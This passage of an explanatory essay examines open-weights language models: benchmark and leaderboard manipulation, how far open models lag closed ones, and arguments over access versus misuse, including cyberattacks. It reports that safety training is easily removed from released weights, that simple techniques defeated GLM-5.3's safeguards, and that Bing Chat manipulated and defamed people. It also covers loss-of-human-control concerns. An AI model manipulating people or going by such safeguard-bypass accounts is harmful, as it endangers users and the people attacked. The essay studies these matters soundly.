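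DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source" and disclosed an unusual amount about its method in the accompanying paper. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) still classes DeepSeek's models as open weights, reserving "open source" for developers who also release training data and code. Few well-known developers do. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

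### Edwards on benchmarks

All three companies announced their models with tables of benchmark scores, which Edwards distrusted. He preferred "vibemarking" on Chatbot Arena, as he wrote in a July 2024 passage from an unidentified article. The passage begins "As we've noted many times since March", so this was already a settled view. In March 2024 he had reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 had overtaken GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena.

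Chatbot Arena hides the models' names during voting and converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. In December 2023, the chat versions of Mixtral and Llama 2 70B had 1,121 and 1,077 points, a 44-point gap that means users would prefer Mixtral about 56% of the time. The two models had been less than one percentage point apart on MMLU.

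Edwards had good reason to look beyond exam scores. Even Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accept that multiple-choice tests fail to reflect how people use these models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed critique of Chatbot Arena. But they also found that large companies could manipulate Arena's ratings. They studied 2 million votes on 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025, a period when Edwards was writing.

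The site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Every rating is partly luck, so the best of many is likely to be too high even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. The version Meta entered publicly was also not the one people could download. The site's operators wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

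Open-weights models were also at a disadvantage because the site showed them to users less often. Together, 83 of them received about 30% of the data from votes, while OpenAI and Google received about 20% each. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment, but they disclosed this.

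Votes are still good evidence of what Edwards said he wanted to measure, the experience of using a chatbot. They are much weaker evidence that the chatbot's answers are correct, since users often can't tell. The leaderboard was also less independent of the companies than it looked in 2024, and it was least reliable for the open-weights models that people run at home.

### The gap in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open-weights model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis. When they came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's July 2024 release, was 71 days behind.

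On 3 December 2026 the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind, counting from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score. The best American open-weights model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

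Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so Raschka's figures may understate the gap. They may also understate it because, as he points out, the companies could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

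None of these figures is for a model people can run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

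## How did access weigh against misuse, and where did Edwards stand?

Open weights let people use a model privately and without depending on the company that made it, but that company can't see what they do with their copies or take the copies back. People have argued over this trade-off since the week LLaMA leaked, when the main worry was spam. By late 2026 it was hacking. Edwards covered some of the models involved, but he has no known statement weighing access against misuse.

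### Warnings after the LLaMA leak

After the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote in a tweet quoted by Towards AI, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money. Scammers usually send everyone the same text, but a language model can write a different message for each target. CyberScoop said that most harmful uses of LLaMA would take a fair amount of technical skill, but that generating spam or disinformation was "eminently possible".

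In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that a flood of disinformation was coming. They argued that disinformation was already very cheap to produce, so cheaper text would change little, and that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years. But they worried about personalised conversation, which can be much more persuasive than a single untargeted message. They thought this was probably the biggest threat from language models, for fraud as well as disinformation.

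Meta defended sharing LLaMA with researchers, who it said could help evaluate the model. It acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution gave Meta credit for seeking a balance, but said the leak had left the company "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no approved way to get LLaMA, while any malicious person who looked for it could find it.

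Meserole's criticism could support tighter control or a full public release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that every additional model in circulation was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability, and he called the trend towards wider release a "race to the bottom". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also has a commercial interest in the question. Supporters of open research replied that outsiders could find flaws and biases that a developer had missed. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that these supporters also expected the leak to push developers into building safeguards.

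The warnings reached Congress in June 2023, when Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They listed spam, fraud, malware and harassment among their concerns. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to the public.

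On the day he got LLaMA running, Willison listed romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation among the likely uses, and said radicalisation worried him a lot. Companies like OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" by limiting what people could do with their models, which local models removed. But he wrote that the technology was "not going to be un-invented", so the priority should be to find constructive uses for it.

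This argument is strong for LLaMA, since nobody could collect the copies people had already downloaded, but weaker for the next model, because its developer can still decide not to release it. Willison (2023) was himself unsure. That April, in *Thoughts on AI safety*, he leaned towards openness but asked, "What if the risks of misuse outweigh the benefits of openness?" He noted that people on 4chan were already trying to train "anti-woke" models.

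### What users gain

Privacy is one of the simplest reasons to run a model locally. An interviewee in Hutson's Nature article *Forget ChatGPT* warned that sending people's identifiable data to a commercial service could break data-protection rules. A researcher with patient records can avoid the problem by keeping the records and the model on one machine.

Open weights don't guarantee privacy, however, because many people use open-weights models on someone else's servers. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz advised against giving DeepSeek's own service anything confidential. R1 was too large for a laptop, although one enthusiast ran a quantized copy on two high-end Macs. Most people who wanted the full model had to trust DeepSeek or another company that hosted it.

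Users also gain independence from the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Running a downloaded model also avoids any filter on the developer's website, but not the restrictions trained into the weights. DeepSeek's website cut off answers about subjects that the Chinese government censors, while a copy of R1 running outside the website, cited by Mowshowitz, gave a reasonable account of the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. But a user who tried versions with 7, 8 and 70 billion weights, the sizes of three of the distilled models, met frequent refusals.

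Some research depends on having the weights, including AISI's work on what happens inside models. Meta's original plan for LLaMA would have given approved researchers the weights without releasing them publicly, though the leak showed how easily such an arrangement can fail. The plan would also have excluded hobbyists like Willison, who had no institution behind them and wanted to see what they could build.

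Competition was another consideration. Willison said that control by "just a few giant companies" felt wrong to him, given the technology's effect on society. R1 also put pressure on prices. DeepSeek charged about $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Mowshowitz still rated o1 slightly higher, but wrote that "you absolutely cannot argue with the price".

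### Mowshowitz's case against open weights

Mowshowitz liked using R1 and told readers not to panic about it. But he objected to where the practice of releasing weights would lead as models improved.

He began with the fact that releasing a model's weights is permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can restrict the model or shut it down, but it can do nothing about copies of weights it has already published.

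He thinks safety training doesn't solve this because people with the weights can remove it. AISI agrees that training a model to refuse harmful requests is "often easily reversible". Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research that got past the content filters on a hosted model. But the company running a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair a safeguard after it fails.

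Mowshowitz also argued that other people can make a released model more capable. DeepSeek's V3 had cost about $6 million in computing. Turning it into R1 had cost perhaps another $2 million to $3 million, according to an estimate by Anthropic's Claude that he considered reasonable, and many organisations could afford that. A company's tests before release therefore cover only the first version, and someone else may soon build a stronger one from it.

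He considered two arguments in defence of open-weights models. The first was that they were not yet capable enough to cause the worst harms. He accepted this for R1 but did not expect it to stay true. The second was that "good guys" would have better AI than attackers and could use it to protect everyone. He thought this depended on whether defence was easier than attack, and on whether the defenders kept their lead and were willing to use it.

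Mowshowitz also feared that humans could end up with little control even if no criminals misused AI. If everyone had very capable AI that nobody could restrict, people might have to hand over more and more decisions to it to keep up with their competitors. This argument concerns systems far more capable than R1, and it is much harder to test than a prediction about spam or hacking.

### The cybersecurity gap

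In 2026, events in cybersecurity tested the "good guys" defence in practice. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weights model with similar skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Critics replied that safeguards become harder to enforce after people download a model and alter it.

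Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits with AISI's experience, since safeguards had barely interfered with its tests of earlier open-weights models. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

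In October, Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), compared models for Epoch AI on an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Weights | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
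| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between closed models from March and April, which were six to seven months old by mid-October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so small differences between models mean little. The gap is about twice the three months that Raschka found on general benchmarks in December. But the best open-weights model in his comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out after Epoch AI's analysis, so the gap in cybersecurity may have changed since.

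The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have an open-weights model of similar ability, but they then have to write a fix and get people to install it. If they find a flaw in the second month and publish a fix in the third, a hospital that takes a year to update its software is still exposed when the open-weights model arrives.

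The usable time is also shorter than six or seven months, because that figure includes the weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, the weights came out at the end of August, when the closed models on either side of GLM-5.3 were about four to six months old. AISI measured from release to release and found a similar gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weights models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure came from simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

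Publishing a fix can also help attackers. The code for open-source programs such as the Firefox browser is public, so attackers can sometimes study a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. For these flaws, a defender's lead is the time between the fix appearing in the code and reaching users, however far ahead the closed models are.

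None of this shows how much harm open-weights models have done. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released openly in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaws, for instance, an attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. But he conceded that "fine" might understate the cost and work of securing so much software.

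Two months without a disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though attackers may need more time or may go unnoticed. The disclosures only weakly support those predictions, because defenders using closed models also find flaws.

### Edwards' own statements

Edwards' strongest known criticism of an AI product was of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had begun manipulating and defaming people soon after its launch. In a passage that Willison quoted on 16 February 2023, Edwards called it "deeply unethical" to "give a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company". He also wrote that it was wrong to imply that the chatbot was an accurate source of knowledge. A language model can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and people are more likely to believe a false statement when a company they know presents it as an answer. Edwards added that it was "deeply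 manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had human feelings.

In August 2025 Edwards described language models as "intelligence without agency", meaning that a chatbot can give an intelligent answer without being someone who has intentions and can stand behind what they say. He also used the Latin phrase "vox sine persona" (voice without person) and wrote that the voice came from "no one at all", not even from many people collectively. This view helps explain the second complaint about Bing Chat, since a product that seems to have feelings suggests a person who isn't there.

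Both statements are about deception and false personality in chatbots, not about releasing weights, and they could support either side of the argument over release. Someone running LLaMA at home has no trillion-dollar company vouching for the answers, which removes part of Edwards' objection. But LLaMA also produces fabricated answers, and anyone with the weights can train it to imitate a person.

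Edwards was more hopeful in July 2024, when he wrote that language models could help people carry ideas from one field to another. He expected humans to make the breakthroughs and thought the models worked best on information that users supplied. These views apply equally to open and closed models. The Nintendo game he built with a language model inside suggests that he enjoys tinkering with local models, but people can enjoy that and still oppose releasing powerful ones.

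Searches outside Ars Technica found no direct statement by Edwards about open weights. The available sources therefore don't show how he weighed access against misuse, or whether he took a side.
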